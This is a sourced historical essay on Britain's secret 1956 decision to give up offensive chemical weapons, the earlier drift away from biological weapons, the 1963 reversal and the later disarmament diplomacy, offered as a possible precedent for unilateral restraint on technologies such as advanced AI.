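# Britain's abandonment of offensive biological and chemical weapons in the 1950s as a precedent for unilateral restraint

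## What weapons and programmes did Britain have by the mid-1950s?

In July 1956 the Cabinet Defence Committee, the senior ministers who set British defence policy, decided to give up the country's offensive chemical weapons programme. Work on offensive biological weapons wound down in the same decade. No treaty required either step, so the case is a possible precedent for unilateral restraint, in which one actor decides not to develop, keep or use a technology without any agreement binding others to do the same. How well it can guide a state or company considering holding back from advanced AI depends partly on how much Britain had to give up.

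Chemical weapons poison people. *Britain and Disarmament* (Walker, 2016), a history that grew partly out of research papers for the Foreign Office, describes chemical agents ranging from substances that kill in tiny doses to ones that only irritate. Many of the ingredients are also used in pesticides and medicines. Biological weapons use microorganisms that cause illness in people, animals or plants, or toxins that some living things produce. Walker writes that they are easier to make than nuclear weapons, but that Britain still found making them far from trivial in the early 1950s.

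An offensive programme covers the research, development, production and stockpiling meant to give a state usable weapons. Defensive work aims to protect people through special clothing, detectors, medical treatment and decontamination. The two overlap because testing a detector requires some of the agent it is supposed to detect. A laboratory that makes small amounts of a lethal agent may therefore be doing defensive work. Outsiders have to judge by the work's scale and purpose, which are both hard for them to observe.

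The Geneva Protocol of 1925 was the only international law that constrained Britain's chemical and biological weapons. It banned their use in war but left states free to research, develop and manufacture them, as Duxbury (2023) points out in *Biological Weapons Testing at Porton Down*. Most parties also reserved the right to reply in kind if attacked first, and Walker calls the result, in effect, a no-first-use agreement. Britain took the same view. In Hansard (1955), the official record of Parliament, Harold Macmillan, then Minister of Defence, describes the government as bound by the Protocol subject to its right to retaliate in kind. So Britain could lawfully hold a retaliatory capability, meaning weapons kept only to answer an enemy's use of the same kind.

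### The biological programme

Britain began its biological weapons research in 1940 at Porton Down, the Wiltshire site where it had studied chemical warfare since 1916. Paul Fildes, a bacteriologist from the Medical Research Council, led the work. According to Duxbury, Fildes had orders to develop a biological bomb that Britain could use at once if attacked.

In a secret report of September 1945, the Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, argued that nobody could tell which disease an enemy might choose, so Britain had "to rely on offence as the only effective means of defence" (quoted at length in Jones and Lewis, *Churchill's Anthrax Bombs*, 1987). That idea shaped the programme for another decade.

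Britain's first biological weapon was a crude one, cattle cakes dosed with anthrax to kill German livestock. A catalogue entry at The National Archives records that ministers agreed on 2 January 1942 to make and store them, and Porton prepared five million that year. In October 1944 the committee in charge of biological warfare wrote that it attached no great importance to them. The cakes presumably made up most of the biological weapon production that Archie Hamilton, a defence minister, described to Parliament as "very limited" (Hansard, 1992). He said production had stopped in 1943, once Britain had the stockpile it required.

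The second weapon was an anthrax bomb for use against people, which Britain never acquired in quantity. In March 1944 Winston Churchill approved an order for 500,000 bombs from the United States, which planners thought enough for retaliation against six large German cities. By October they had concluded that they might need eight times as many, but the Chiefs of Staff let the original order stand as a token. According to the October survey, four years of work in Britain, three in Canada and one in the United States had yielded just two developed weapons, and nobody had yet shown that producing the bomb was feasible. Britain could not have fought this kind of war on any effective scale before the spring of 1945. Duxbury lists the bomb among the weapons that Porton "designed and produced", but the Chiefs' own report of September 1945, which is the better source on this point, describes it as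 not yet produced in quantity.

Historians have argued over what the bomb was for. Barton Bernstein, an American historian, suggested in 1987 that British leaders may have considered using it first, since a secret weapon could not deter anyone. Jones and Lewis reply that announcing an unfinished weapon would have invited attack from an enemy who already had one. R. V. Jones had headed scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry during the war and was defending former colleagues, so his word alone would not settle much. But the papers he and Lewis quote fairly consistently describe the bomb as a means of retaliation. By contrast, Churchill pressed for the use of gas against Germany in the summer of 1944, and gave way only when his military advisers opposed him.

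After Germany's defeat, the Chiefs of Staff asked for the programme to continue in peacetime. They argued that the anthrax bomb might kill half the population of a city the size of Stuttgart in one raid, and that an island made an ideal target because the attacker need not fear the disease spreading back to his own side. The new Labour government's Defence Committee agreed in October 1945. Porton's biological section became the Microbiological Research Department, and David Henderson took it over from Fildes in 1946. A board of scientists and a subcommittee of the Chiefs of Staff supervised the work. Duxbury writes that it soon became a top priority.

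The Royal Air Force wanted an anti-personnel biological bomb for strategic use. It set this out in an Air Staff requirement, its formal statement of a weapon it needed, which was before the government's scientific advisers by April 1947. Balmer (2001), in *Project Red Admiral*, traces the requirement to the period immediately after the war and writes that the bomb was to be in operation by 1955. According to a post on an aviation forum, *Further Developments-Project Red Admiral*, the Air Staff issued the requirement in 1946, with an early target date of 1951, and wanted a bomb comparable to the atomic bomb in strategic effect. A forum post is weak evidence, but the aim would make sense for a country that did not test its own atomic bomb until 1952.

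The research on this bomb, code-named Red Admiral, took place mainly on the chemical side of Porton. Balmer treats Red Admiral, the experimental plants for growing agents in bulk and the outdoor trials as separate parts of the programme, all of them products of the "offence for defence" policy.

The trials took place at sea. Between 1948 and 1955 Porton scientists ran five series of them with live agents and thousands of animals:

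- Harness, off Antigua
- Cauldron, off Scotland, in 1952
- Hesperus, also off Scotland
- Ozone, in the Bahamas, from February to May 1954
- Negation, in the Bahamas, finishing in 1955

Duxbury finds the results of Harness patchy. The scientists described it as a success in some respects and a complete failure in others, and she argues that this ambiguity helped them make the case for further trials. She credits Balmer with a similar point about the whole programme, that scientific advisers who openly admitted how little they knew about the weapons' destructive power were better placed to ask for money to find out.

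But money and will seem to have run short. A review of Balmer's book *Britain and Biological Warfare* in the Journal of Military and Veterans' Health describes repeated delays over approval, gaps in policy, funding shortfalls, and considerable ambivalence about offensive work, with a gradual drift away from it. No bomb was in service by the target year of 1955. If Hamilton is right that Britain made no biological weapons after 1943, then a decade of post-war research, five sea trials and a formal requirement added nothing to the stockpile.

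### The chemical programme

Chemical weapons were different because Britain had used them. Germany released chlorine gas at Ypres in April 1915, and British forces retaliated with gas at Loos that September. Schmidt (2017), in *Preparing for Poison Warfare*, counts over 50,000 British casualties in the battle, including hundreds of soldiers gassed by their own side when the cloud changed direction. The Ministry of Munitions concluded that it needed a proper testing ground, and early in 1916 the government took over 2,886 acres near the village of Porton. The site soon grew to more than 6,200 acres.

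Between the wars Britain put more effort into protection against gas than into chemical weapons. John Spellar, a defence minister who set out the history in Hansard (2000), claimed that by 1939 Britain could protect itself and its forces against gas better than any other nation, while its capacity to retaliate was more limited and expanded greatly only during the war. He thought this preparedness did much to keep Germany from using gas. According to Schmidt, however, the Allies came very close to starting chemical warfare themselves and would have done so if the military situation had required it. Both accounts could be true. Anyone in the 1950s who accepted Spellar's version had a reason to keep a stockpile, since preparedness appeared to have helped deter Germany.

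Britain stopped producing chemical weapons in 1945 because it had enough. Hamilton included captured German stocks in that total but gave no tonnages. The only figures to hand come from another forum post, *A short run through Chemical Weapons*, and are only a rough guide. It puts the bulk stock of mustard, the blistering agent used in the First World War, at 9,500 tons in 1946. About 4,500 tons of that went into new weapons in 1952 and 1953, which, if correct, means Britain was still filling mustard weapons seven years after it stopped making mustard. The other 5,000 tons stayed in storage tunnels until the end of the decade.

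The German stocks mattered because they gave Britain a nerve agent weapon of a type it could not yet manufacture. German chemists had discovered the nerve agents, which were far more lethal than anything in the British arsenal, and Allied forces found shells and bombs filled with them in 1945. The same post describes more than 71,000 captured aircraft bombs stored at RAF Llandwrog in Wales. It calls the filling sarin, but the bombs held tabun, the earlier of the two main German agents. The bombs were ageing, and in 1955 the government began to dump them at sea.

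Britain needed a factory to make its own nerve agent weapons. The services chose sarin. Porton Down was too close to towns and industry for production, so the Ministry of Supply took over a disused airfield at Nancekuke, on the thinly populated north coast of Cornwall. Subterranea Britannica's *History of RAF Portreath* describes a plan to build first a small plant to work out the process, then a vast automated one to make sarin and fill weapons with it. The site opened in 1951, and its pilot plant could produce up to one ton of nerve agent a week.

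Accounts of when the pilot plant ran differ a little. A ministerial answer in Hansard (1990) gives 1953 to 1956, while Subterranea Britannica dates the start of production to 1954. Graham Pearson, the head of Porton Down, wrote in a letter printed in Hansard (1995) that Nancekuke made about 20 tonnes between 1951 and 1956. These figures probably include smaller-scale work before the plant opened. Whichever dates are right, the plant ran well below capacity, since 20 tonnes is about 20 weeks of full output.

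The purpose of the 20 tonnes is less clear. Subterranea Britannica calls them a stockpile. Pearson, drawing on the establishment's records, wrote that staff used most of the sarin to study how well it kept in storage, then destroyed it. Candy Atherton, the local MP, told the Commons in 2000 that 20 tonnes seemed a large amount for research alone. Her doubt is reasonable, but even Pearson's explanation does not make the work defensive. A country studies how well a chemical agent keeps because it is considering stockpiling it, and Spellar said openly that Britain meant to base its chemical weapons on sarin.

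The government was still debating whether Britain should have such weapons at all. *The British nerve agent debate* (King, 2019) describes a long, secret argument over whether to acquire nerve agents for possible first use against the Soviet Union, hold them purely as a deterrent, or press for disarmament, either by Britain alone or by international agreement. The services disagreed with one another, and officials often disagreed with politicians. Macmillan's assurance to Parliament warrants some caution because it described the government's declared policy, while some war planners were considering alternatives, including first use.

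### What Britain could have used in early 1956

The mustard was usable. If the forum figures are roughly right, Britain had several thousand tons of it in weapons that were only three or four years old, and more stored in bulk. Mustard could injure and obstruct an army, and forces equipped with it could have answered a gas attack with gas. But it dated from 1917 as a weapon and was a poor match for an enemy with nerve agents.

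Britain's nerve agent weapons were the tabun bombs, whose number fell each month as the dumping continued, and it also had whatever remained of the sarin from Nancekuke. The large plant that was to fill British weapons with sarin had been planned but not built, and until it was, Britain could not fight a sustained nerve gas war. Britain had no biological weapons to use, unless some of the cattle cakes had survived from 1942, and those would not have been an effective response to a Soviet attack.

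In a 1952 report, the Chiefs of Staff called both biological warfare and modern chemical warfare untried, and considered their effectiveness largely guesswork. Britain nevertheless had a working process for making sarin, a site with room for a full-scale factory, experienced scientists at Porton and eight years of results from the sea trials. Most of what ministers could give up in 1956 consisted of weapons that Britain had fully or partly learned how to make but had not yet paid for.

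## What did ministers decide in 1956, and why?

On 4 July 1956 the Minister of Defence, Sir Walter Monckton, sent the Cabinet Defence Committee a revised memorandum headed "Chemical Warfare Policy". The committee, which the Prime Minister, Anthony Eden, normally chaired, considered it on 10 July and agreed that Britain should abandon its offensive chemical weapons programme. Ministers did not announce the decision.

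Ministers mainly gave up a plan to build a large sarin factory to follow the pilot plant at Nancekuke. Military Wiki attributes the loss of the large plant to the 1956 decision. The site is written by volunteers and so is a weak source, but the claim is plausible because the pilot plant stopped making sarin in the same year. Porton Down's official role also became solely defensive in 1956, according to the National Archives' *War Office, Ministry of Supply, Ministry of Defence*, a catalogue entry for the establishment's reports. Britain had disposed of its remaining chemical weapons by 1960, according to a written answer by John Reid, a defence minister, in Hansard (1997).

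Ministers also let Porton continue studying the agents for defensive purposes. Harold Watkinson, Minister of Defence in 1960, described the policy in Hansard (1960) as research to assess the threat from biological and chemical weapons and to prepare defences. Nancekuke stayed open, became a division of Porton in 1962 and closed only in 1980. Britain also kept its reservation to the Geneva Protocol, so it still had the legal right to retaliate in kind after giving up the means to do so. A later government that wanted the weapons back would have to pay for a factory, but it would already have a proven process and employ chemists who understood it.

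Britain was already dumping one part of its arsenal, the captured German tabun bombs, in the Atlantic before the committee met. Operation Sandcastle, as the dumping was called, began because the bombs were in bad condition. They had fuzes fitted, which made them dangerous to store, and by July 1947 some were leaking. Crews defuzed and sealed 500 bombs a week, and in 1951 the storage site gained 21 hangars to shelter them, but they kept deteriorating. In June 1954 the government decided to get rid of them all because they no longer had any military value and would only become more dangerous.

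The first ship went down with 16,000 bombs in July 1955, and a second with 28,737 on 30 May 1956. Nearly two-thirds of the roughly 71,000 bombs had gone by the July 1956 meeting. The last 26,000 followed eleven days after it, under a plan that was already two years old. Sandcastle cleared up a hazard and should not be credited to ministers as an act of restraint. It may have made their choice clearer, though, because without the tabun Britain would have to pay for new sarin weapons or have no nerve agent weapons at all.

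### Biological weapons and the disputed date

Ministry of Defence officials later wrote as if the 1956 decision had covered biological as well as chemical weapons. They did this in guidelines telling staff which files to withhold from the public even after the usual thirty years. The Independent's *Cabinet defied over chemical warfare* quotes the guidelines' reference to a mid-1950s decision by the Cabinet Defence Committee "to abandon offensive capabilities in CW/BW" (chemical and biological warfare).

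There are reasons to doubt that the July paper went that far. Its title mentions only chemical warfare, whereas the Minister of Defence called his memorandum "Biological and Chemical Warfare Policy" when ministers returned to the subject in 1963. This suggests that Whitehall named both kinds of weapon when it meant both. Biological research at Porton also had its own establishment and advisory board, and the National Archives entry describes the chemical change precisely but gives no date for a similar biological one.

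On 17 April 1957, nine months after the decision, the Labour MP Emrys Hughes asked Duncan Sandys in the Commons how far he would go on spending money on bacteriological weapons when hydrogen bombs could already destroy cities. Sandys, who had become Minister of Defence that January and was reviewing the armed forces, replied that he was reviewing all military research, "including work in this sphere" (Hansard). If the committee had already closed the biological programme, he could have given Hughes a firmer answer. His reply is hard to reconcile with a complete end to the programme in July 1956, though it isn't conclusive, because defensive research also cost money and a minister guarding a secret decision might well have answered vaguely.

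The historian Brian Balmer gives a different account of the biological side. He describes a "drift" in policy from offence to defence over some years, without one decisive meeting. The review of his book *Britain and Biological Warfare* in the Journal of Military and Veterans' Health contrasts this with the Soviet programme of the late twentieth century, which had enormous resources. Britain never committed money on that scale, and the reviewer doubts that the weapons would necessarily have worked if it had. The dates fit Balmer's description, since the sea trials ended in 1955 with no bomb in service. Ministers in 1956 had no biological stockpile to scrap or factory to cancel, so they could let the offensive work lapse by not renewing it.

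Most likely, the committee made a decision about chemical weapons in July 1956, when offensive biological work had already lost most of its momentum, and officials looking back decades later conflated the two. The guidelines are evidence against this reading, because their drafters had access to closed files. But the drafters were writing a filing rule, and the exact scope of a thirty-year-old paper hardly mattered for that purpose.

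This partly explains why writers date Britain's renunciation to 1956, 1957 or the late 1950s. They are dating different events. Ministers made the chemical decision in 1956. Sandys's review came in 1957, when the biological department at Porton was also renamed the Microbiological Research Establishment. Britain got rid of its last chemical weapons some time before 1960. In March 1960 Watkinson told the Commons that Britain was not stockpiling chemical or biological weapons, and by then a defensive policy covering both was on the public record.

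Later ministers added to the confusion over when Britain gave up these weapons. In the 1992 answer in Hansard, Archie Hamilton put the end of both kinds in the late 1950s. In Hansard (1996), James Arbuthnot said only that Britain had had no offensive chemical capability since the 1950s. A year later Reid agreed about chemical weapons but said that Britain had possessed no offensive biological capability "since shortly after the second world war". That was about a decade earlier than Hamilton's date, though both men spoke for the same ministry.

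Some of the disagreement is probably about what "capability" means. Reid's date is roughly right if it means weapons that forces could use, because Britain never had any after the wartime cattle cakes. But the date is much too early if a programme to get such weapons counts, since it leaves out a decade of post-war work. Hamilton's version wrongly implies that Britain still had biological weapons to abandon in the late 1950s.

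### Money and the hydrogen bomb

In the same retention guidelines, the officials warned that papers from the years after the decision often showed the motive to be "economic rather than the unilateral enthusiasm for arms control" that the government had lately been stressing. They gave this as one reason for keeping such papers closed.

This evidence deserves some weight, because the officials were writing for colleagues and what they wrote was awkward for their own ministry. But the papers they had in mind came from departments such as the Ministry of Supply, which were reluctant to carry out the decision and took more than a decade to do so. A department that loses a programme it wanted is likely to blame cost-cutting, whatever the ministers' reasons were.

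The defence budget still supports them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Behind Britain’s New Defense Policy*, published in June 1957, put defence at about a third of the national budget and a tenth of gross national product, a heavier burden than in any other NATO country except the United States. Defence also took two-thirds of Britain's spending on scientific research and development. The research share may matter more here, because a sarin factory and its weapons would have needed chemists and engineers as well as money. The Suez crisis, which often features in accounts of British retrenchment, cannot have been the cause, because Egypt nationalised the canal on 26 July 1956, sixteen days after the committee met.

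The magazine also called it nonsense to argue that a defence budget of £1.6 billion had crippled the economy. If that is right, Britain could have afforded nerve agent weapons had ministers ranked them high enough. So the economic explanation is incomplete, because it doesn't explain why ministers ranked chemical weapons so low.

John Walker, in *Britain and Disarmament*, attributes the end of both offensive programmes to economic pressures and to the nuclear programme. Nuclear weapons competed for the same money and could do the same job. A country that could threaten Soviet cities with hydrogen bombs might reasonably think it had an answer to a Soviet gas attack. Hughes, who was on the left of the Labour Party, based his question to Sandys on the same reasoning, so the idea was not confined to the defence staffs.

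The timing suggests that nuclear weapons influenced the decision. According to the British Academy's timeline of the nuclear programme, the Cabinet agreed on 26 July 1954 to make a hydrogen bomb, and the government announced its intention in February 1955. By the time the Defence Committee gave up gas, the air force also had the Valiant, the first jet Britain built to carry nuclear weapons. Britain did not begin testing a hydrogen bomb until 1957, so ministers were partly relying on a weapon they expected to have.

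Glenn Cross, who has compared the British and American biological programmes, argues more generally that possessing nuclear weapons changed how governments judged the usefulness of biological ones. His comparison also shows the limits of this argument, because the United States had many more nuclear weapons than Britain and kept its offensive biological programme until 1969. American interest in germ weapons rose at moments of tension such as the Korean War, even as the nuclear arsenal grew. Nuclear weapons made it possible to do without gas and germs, but a richer country could decide to have all three. Britain had to choose, which is why Walker's two causes explain the decision better together than either does alone.

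There was also a military objection to the choice. A government might hesitate to answer a gas attack on its troops with a hydrogen bomb, and an enemy might count on that hesitation. In 1956 ministers accepted the risk. By 1963 strategic thinking had shifted, which was one of several reasons for reversing the decision on paper.

### Technical trouble and American help

Technical disappointment explains the abandonment of biological weapons better than that of chemical weapons. Years of work on biological weapons had produced no bomb, while the chemical programme had no comparable failure. Nancekuke could make sarin, and the next step was to build a bigger version of a plant that worked. The tabun bombs had been a disappointment, but they were old, foreign and badly stored, and their condition was, if anything, a reason to replace them.

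Britain had also abandoned radiological weapons, now almost forgotten, slightly earlier. These would have spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and British scientists, many of them also working on the atomic bomb, had high hopes for them. The historian William King (2021) finds that Britain had dropped them by 1955, which he attributes to technical difficulty, cost, aversion to the weapons and competition from other arms. This makes the 1956 decision look less exceptional, because Britain gave up several unconventional weapons within a few years while keeping nuclear weapons, which it valued most.

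Reliance on the United States is harder to document as a motive, although it must have made the decision easier. The two countries shared their chemical research closely, so Britain helped its ally learn about nerve gases while giving up its own chemical weapons. Hansard (1960) records Watkinson explaining on 30 March that they exchanged results at the research stage and that each could use the information as it liked. An MP pressed him about a ministry spokesman's statement, earlier that month, that Britain had given the Americans details of nerve gases of unprecedented power.

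That could have reassured ministers in two ways. Soviet planners would have to reckon with American gas in any European war, and Britain would keep up with the science without paying for production. But Watkinson was talking about research, which he presented as an aid to defence. Sharing research is not a promise to supply weapons or to use them on Britain's behalf. King counts Anglo-American relations among the influences on the nerve agent debate from 1945 to 1976, which is a weaker claim than saying that ministers disarmed in 1956 because they trusted Washington to stay armed.

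### Disarmament and moral aversion

Ministers did not publicise the decision, which suggests that they did not mean it as a step towards disarmament. A renunciation can set an example or earn a concession only if other governments hear about it. Publicity would also have helped ministers at home, since Walker writes that no British government of the period could risk being seen to avoid or obstruct disarmament. In November 1955 Selwyn Lloyd, then Minister of Defence, had refused to discuss the development of chemical and biological weapons, on the ground that disclosure would be against the public interest (Hansard 1955). After the decision, Sandys could have mentioned it to Hughes but chose to talk about his review instead.

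Britain was also under no outside pressure to disarm in this field. Its nuclear programme faced a possible test ban and possible limits on making the material for bombs but, as Walker points out, nothing similar threatened chemical weapons. The secrecy and the lack of outside pressure make disarmament the weakest of the proposed motives.

Moral aversion could have influenced ministers even without public scrutiny, and ministers of this generation did discuss the ethics of weapons in private. On 8 July 1954 the Cabinet debated both the morality and the cost of the hydrogen bomb, then approved it eighteen days later. Moral objections did not stop ministers from acquiring a far more destructive weapon when they thought the country needed it. But such objections could still have counted against chemical weapons, which were expensive, of uncertain value and already associated with the trenches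 of the First World War.

King leaves the most room for this, describing a long conflict between moral norms and military usefulness. *Nerve Agents in Postwar Britain*, the 2021 book that followed his thesis, also gives individuals a larger part than Walker's causes would suggest. One reviewer, Hassan Elbahtimy of King's College London, says the book sheds new light on Eden's role in shaping policy. King's chapter on 1954 to 1957 is titled "Drift, Decline, and a Stubborn Prime Minister", so he sees both some of Balmer's drift on the chemical side and the influence of one man's will. He also argues that public protest helped to change policy. That can hardly apply to the secret decision of 1956, and fits the campaigns of the 1960s much better.

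These historians are partly explaining different things. Balmer asks how a biological programme with high priority in 1947 could fade without anyone cancelling it, and attributes this to committees, delays and lack of money. Cross starts from what leaders thought the weapons were useful for. Walker and King disagree more directly, since both deal with the chemical decision. Walker's explanation would hold for almost any British government with that budget and that nuclear programme, whereas King's depends more on who was in office and what they found repugnant. The guidelines, the budget and the timing of the nuclear programme support Walker's explanation of the July 1956 decision better than King's. King's account is more convincing on why the argument lasted so long and why ministers and their officials disagreed so often.

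The emphasis on arms control came later, according to the guidelines. In 1992 Ken Livingstone, a Labour MP, asked the government why Britain had stopped producing these weapons and which committees had made the decision. Hamilton replied that production had stopped in the 1940s because Britain had the stocks it needed. He said Britain had later "unilaterally abandoned" the weapons, a description that was useful to the government because the Chemical Weapons Convention was due to open for signature the following year. He gave no motive for abandoning them and named no committee. He added that the relevant papers were not open to the public and that he could answer the rest of the question only at disproportionate cost.

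## Did the decision hold, and did other states follow?

Britain gave up these weapons less decisively than Hamilton's phrase suggests. Ministers issued no immediate orders after the July 1956 meeting. In May 1963 the Cabinet Defence Committee decided that Britain should have chemical weapons again, but Britain never acquired them. The restraint therefore lasted, but from 1963 it was contrary to government policy, and the 1956 decision can't be the main reason for it.

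### A decision without orders

The Ministry of Defence conceded in its retention guidelines, quoted in The Independent, that there was "no sharp cut-off of offensive-related activity" after the decision. Its example of a paper that might cause embarrassment was an agreement to make 200 to 400 tons of the nerve agents VX or GE. Nancekuke had made about 20 tonnes by 1956. Its pilot plant would have needed roughly four to eight years at full output to make that much, so anyone who signed such an agreement presumably had a new factory in mind.

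The newspaper presented this as officials defying the Cabinet, which is fair for the first seven years, given how reluctant the departments were. But officials took more than a decade to carry out the decision, and from May 1963 ministers wanted the weapons back, so officials who planned for them after that were following instructions. The guidelines, as quoted, give no date for the agreement on VX and GE. If it came after the 1963 decision, it was also in line with what ministers wanted.

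Britain got rid of the weapons faster than it ended the planning. It dumped the last tabun bombs in the Atlantic in July 1956, and the mustard was gone by 1960, though the exact date is uncertain. Watkinson's assurance in Hansard (1960) that Britain was not stockpiling chemical or biological weapons could, taken alone, have meant only that it was not adding to its stocks. Reid's date for the final disposal makes it more likely that he meant Britain had no stocks left.

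### The reversal of 1963

The Chiefs of Staff reopened the question in the autumn of 1962. Their joint planners finished a paper on chemical and biological warfare on 12 October, and the Chiefs discussed and amended it on 1 November. At the end of January 1963, officials prepared a note for the Minister of Defence on Soviet work in the field. The minister sent his own memorandum to the Cabinet Defence Committee in April, and on 3 May the committee agreed that Britain should regain the ability to retaliate with chemical weapons.

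The change may have started well before the review. King's *Nerve Agents in Postwar Britain* covers 1958 to 1963 in a chapter called "Another Reverse Course: From Dependence to Acquisition". If that dating is right, policy began to change while Britain was still disposing of its mustard gas.

One reason was that research had produced nerve agents more powerful than sarin, so the weapons available in 1963 were better than those ministers had turned down. *Britain and Disarmament* also describes a new interest in chemicals that would incapacitate soldiers without killing them, although finding one that worked quickly and had few side effects proved very difficult.

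In 1956 ministers had accepted the risk that a hydrogen bomb might be an unconvincing answer to gas. That risk looked worse as the Soviet Union gained the means to strike back at British cities. The services had also hoped for a wide range of battlefield nuclear warheads, but by the early 1960s the government had cancelled all of those plans. A British commander facing gas in Germany would have had few British weapons to use between ordinary shells and a strategic nuclear strike.

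NATO added to the pressure for the ability to retaliate in kind. *Chemical and Biological Weapons*, an October 1963 memorandum from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, discusses whether Washington should supply chemical munitions to West Germany. These would help meet a requirement from NATO's supreme commander in Europe for the ability to retaliate with chemical weapons. The memorandum came five months after the British decision and so could not have influenced it, but it shows what the commander was asking for.

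New intelligence about the Soviet Union was another reason, though probably the weakest of these. Nicholas Sims of the London School of Economics writes in a review of King's book that ministers and officials were "never sure what nerve agent capabilities the other side held". Such uncertainty can support rearmament as easily as firm evidence can, because a cautious planner assumes the worst.

Ministers reopened the chemical weapons programme they had formally ended, but the biological programme, which had faded without a clear decision, stayed closed even though the minister's memorandum covered both. On 1 May 1968 the Defence Secretary, Denis Healey, told the Commons that Britain neither developed nor produced bacteriological weapons and that they had no role in its deterrent strategy (Hansard (1968)).

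### Why Britain did not rearm

More than two years passed before the services set out what they wanted. In July 1965 they produced a staff requirement for an aircraft spray system for "retaliatory chemical warfare". They had in mind the nerve agent VX, which the United States was already making, so Britain may have been keeping open the option of buying it to avoid the cost of a factory.

By then Harold Wilson's Labour government was in office. Healey wrote to Wilson about chemical warfare in November 1965, noting that Egypt already had some capability, and the Treasury and the Foreign Office both responded within three weeks. Over the next two years the discussion moved from weapons to research. In December 1966 defence research staff reviewed the whole chemical and biological research programme, and through 1967 ministers and scientists argued about the future of the two establishments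 at Porton Down. Since the government was considering how much of its research to keep, it was probably not about to build an arsenal.

No single cancellation explains the plan's failure. Walker describes these as years of gradual retrenchment, when even the nuclear programme was short of money, and refers to "abortive attempts" to carry out the 1963 decision. The public protest that King emphasises probably helped to prevent the plan's revival, but the campaign against Porton peaked in 1968, when the plan had already been stalled for five years. Cost and low priority better explain that stall. Red Admiral, the biological bomb, had failed in much the same way.

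The Chiefs of Staff called for a retaliatory nerve agent capability for more than a decade without getting one. King's history, which runs to 1976, ends with their decision to drop the demand and with Britain submitting a draft treaty to ban chemical weapons.

The decision was still not settled in 1984, when Margaret Thatcher's government considered buying an independent chemical weapons capability for between £100 million and £200 million, according to a Guardian report reprinted in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. The Chiefs of Staff believed that only the ability to retaliate in kind would deter a Soviet chemical attack. The Herald's *Thatcher mooted chemical weapons* quotes Michael Heseltine, the Defence Secretary, calling the lack of this ability a "major gap" in NATO's armoury and saying that a nuclear response "lacked credibility".

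Officials warned that buying gas could cause trouble at home, where the government was already arguing with the public over American cruise missiles, and might weaken support for Britain's nuclear weapons as well. Thatcher acknowledged that ministers might look negligent if they did nothing, but she put off the decision and chose to encourage the Americans to modernise their own stocks. Meanwhile, British forces would get better protective equipment.

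For 37 years after the 1956 decision, British restraint depended on policy alone. In 1993 Britain signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. The treaty bans chemical weapons outright and provides for inspections, so a later government could no longer rearm by a committee vote.

### Keeping an empty arsenal secret

Watkinson's 1960 answer was on the public record, yet later in the decade officials treated the lack of a stockpile as a secret. The 1963 decision helps to explain this, because a government that has privately concluded it needs a weapon has an obvious reason not to announce that it still lacks one. A foreign reader also couldn't be sure from a 1960 statement whether Britain had a stockpile in 1968. If Soviet planners thought Britain might have nerve agents, Britain gained a little deterrence without having to build a stockpile.

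That position came under pressure in 1968. On 6 May the Commons Select Committee on Science and Technology took evidence in private at Porton Down, after promising witnesses that they could mark passages to be left out of the published record. Tam Dalyell, a Labour member of the committee, gave a confidential proof of the evidence to a journalist on the Observer, which ran a story on 26 May. According to Hansard, the Committee of Privileges recommended a reprimand for a breach of privilege and gross contempt of the House. William Hamilton, a Labour MP who opposed the reprimand, said that the leak had revealed nothing related to security. He thought the government had partly conceded Dalyell's case by holding open days at Porton.

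News that Britain had no chemical stockpile also leaked during this row, and ministries argued over how much that mattered. The dispute ran through the summer and reached ministers. Fred Mulley at the Foreign Office wrote to Healey in August, and Healey replied in mid-September. They disagreed about whether there was any secret to protect. A former civil servant later compared the two approaches to poker, in which a player reveals nothing, and bridge, in which he conceals his hand but also wants to send signals with it. The Ministry of Defence presumably had more reason to reveal nothing, since disclosure would end any remaining Soviet doubt about whether Britain had chemical weapons. The Foreign Office was promoting disarmament in Geneva and could present Britain as an example of a country without them.

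In public, the government continued to state its right to retaliate with chemical and biological weapons without mentioning that it had none. On 24 June 1968, during the affair, the defence minister John Morris told the Commons that Britain had reserved this right (Hansard (1968)), which was legally correct.

### What other states did

Other governments could not imitate the 1956 decision because they did not know about it. The United States, Britain's closest ally, was moving the other way. A week after Watkinson's statement about stockpiling, the Labour MPs Frank Allaun and William Warbey told him that the United States would begin full production of a nerve gas developed in Britain the next year (Hansard (1960)). Watkinson did not deny it, and said he was not responsible for American actions.

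Britain had more effect abroad when it proposed a treaty. Disarmament talks since the war had dealt with chemical and biological weapons together and had got nowhere. On 1 July 1968 Mulley said that the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, the negotiating body in Geneva, should give these weapons priority (Hansard 1968). On 6 August Britain submitted a paper on microbiological warfare (listed in CBW Events, *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*). The paper proposed dealing with biological weapons first and leaving chemical ones for later. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, credits this initiative with helping to break the deadlock.

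Mulley then presented a draft convention on 10 July 1969 (Hansard, 1969). The government explained that the draft went further than the Geneva Protocol by also banning the production and possession of biological agents for war (Hansard, *chemical and biological warfare*).

Britain's earlier restraint made this an easy offer, because it had no biological weapons to destroy, as Healey had told Parliament three months before the first paper. Separating biological from chemical weapons also left the chemical requirement of 1963 untouched, which may have made the proposal easier for the Ministry of Defence to accept. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study by Bidgood and Revill (2026) for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), suggests that Britain may also have been deferring to the United States, which did not want a debate on chemical weapons to turn to its use of tear gas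 in Vietnam.

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969. His reasons resembled Britain's in some ways. The United States had a large nuclear arsenal, and his scientific advisers considered germ weapons slow, unreliable and of little use on the battlefield. Unlike British ministers in 1956, he also faced public anger over Vietnam, the open-air testing of VX and the dumping of chemical weapons at sea. But he kept American chemical weapons, promising only not to use them first, so he did not follow Britain's formal decision, which had been about chemical weapons.

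The larger difference was that Nixon announced the decision himself, endorsed the British draft treaty in the same speech and asked other nations to follow. From July 1971 the United States destroyed its stocks and converted its facilities, with wide press coverage, and it invited the Soviet health minister to visit one of the sites. Bidgood and Revill recommend much the same to any state that hopes a unilateral step will lead to an agreement. They say it should specify exactly what it is giving up, show in public that it has done so and tie the step to negotiations, none of which Britain did in 1956.

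Their study compares Nixon's renunciation with Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 halt to nuclear testing and the reciprocal American and Soviet nuclear cuts of 1991. They warn that three cases cannot support a general rule, but they suggest that unilateral steps are more viable once development of a weapon has levelled off, which fits Britain well. British work on biological weapons had stalled by the mid-1950s, and ministers never went back to it. But nerve agents were still improving, and ministers wanted them again within seven years.

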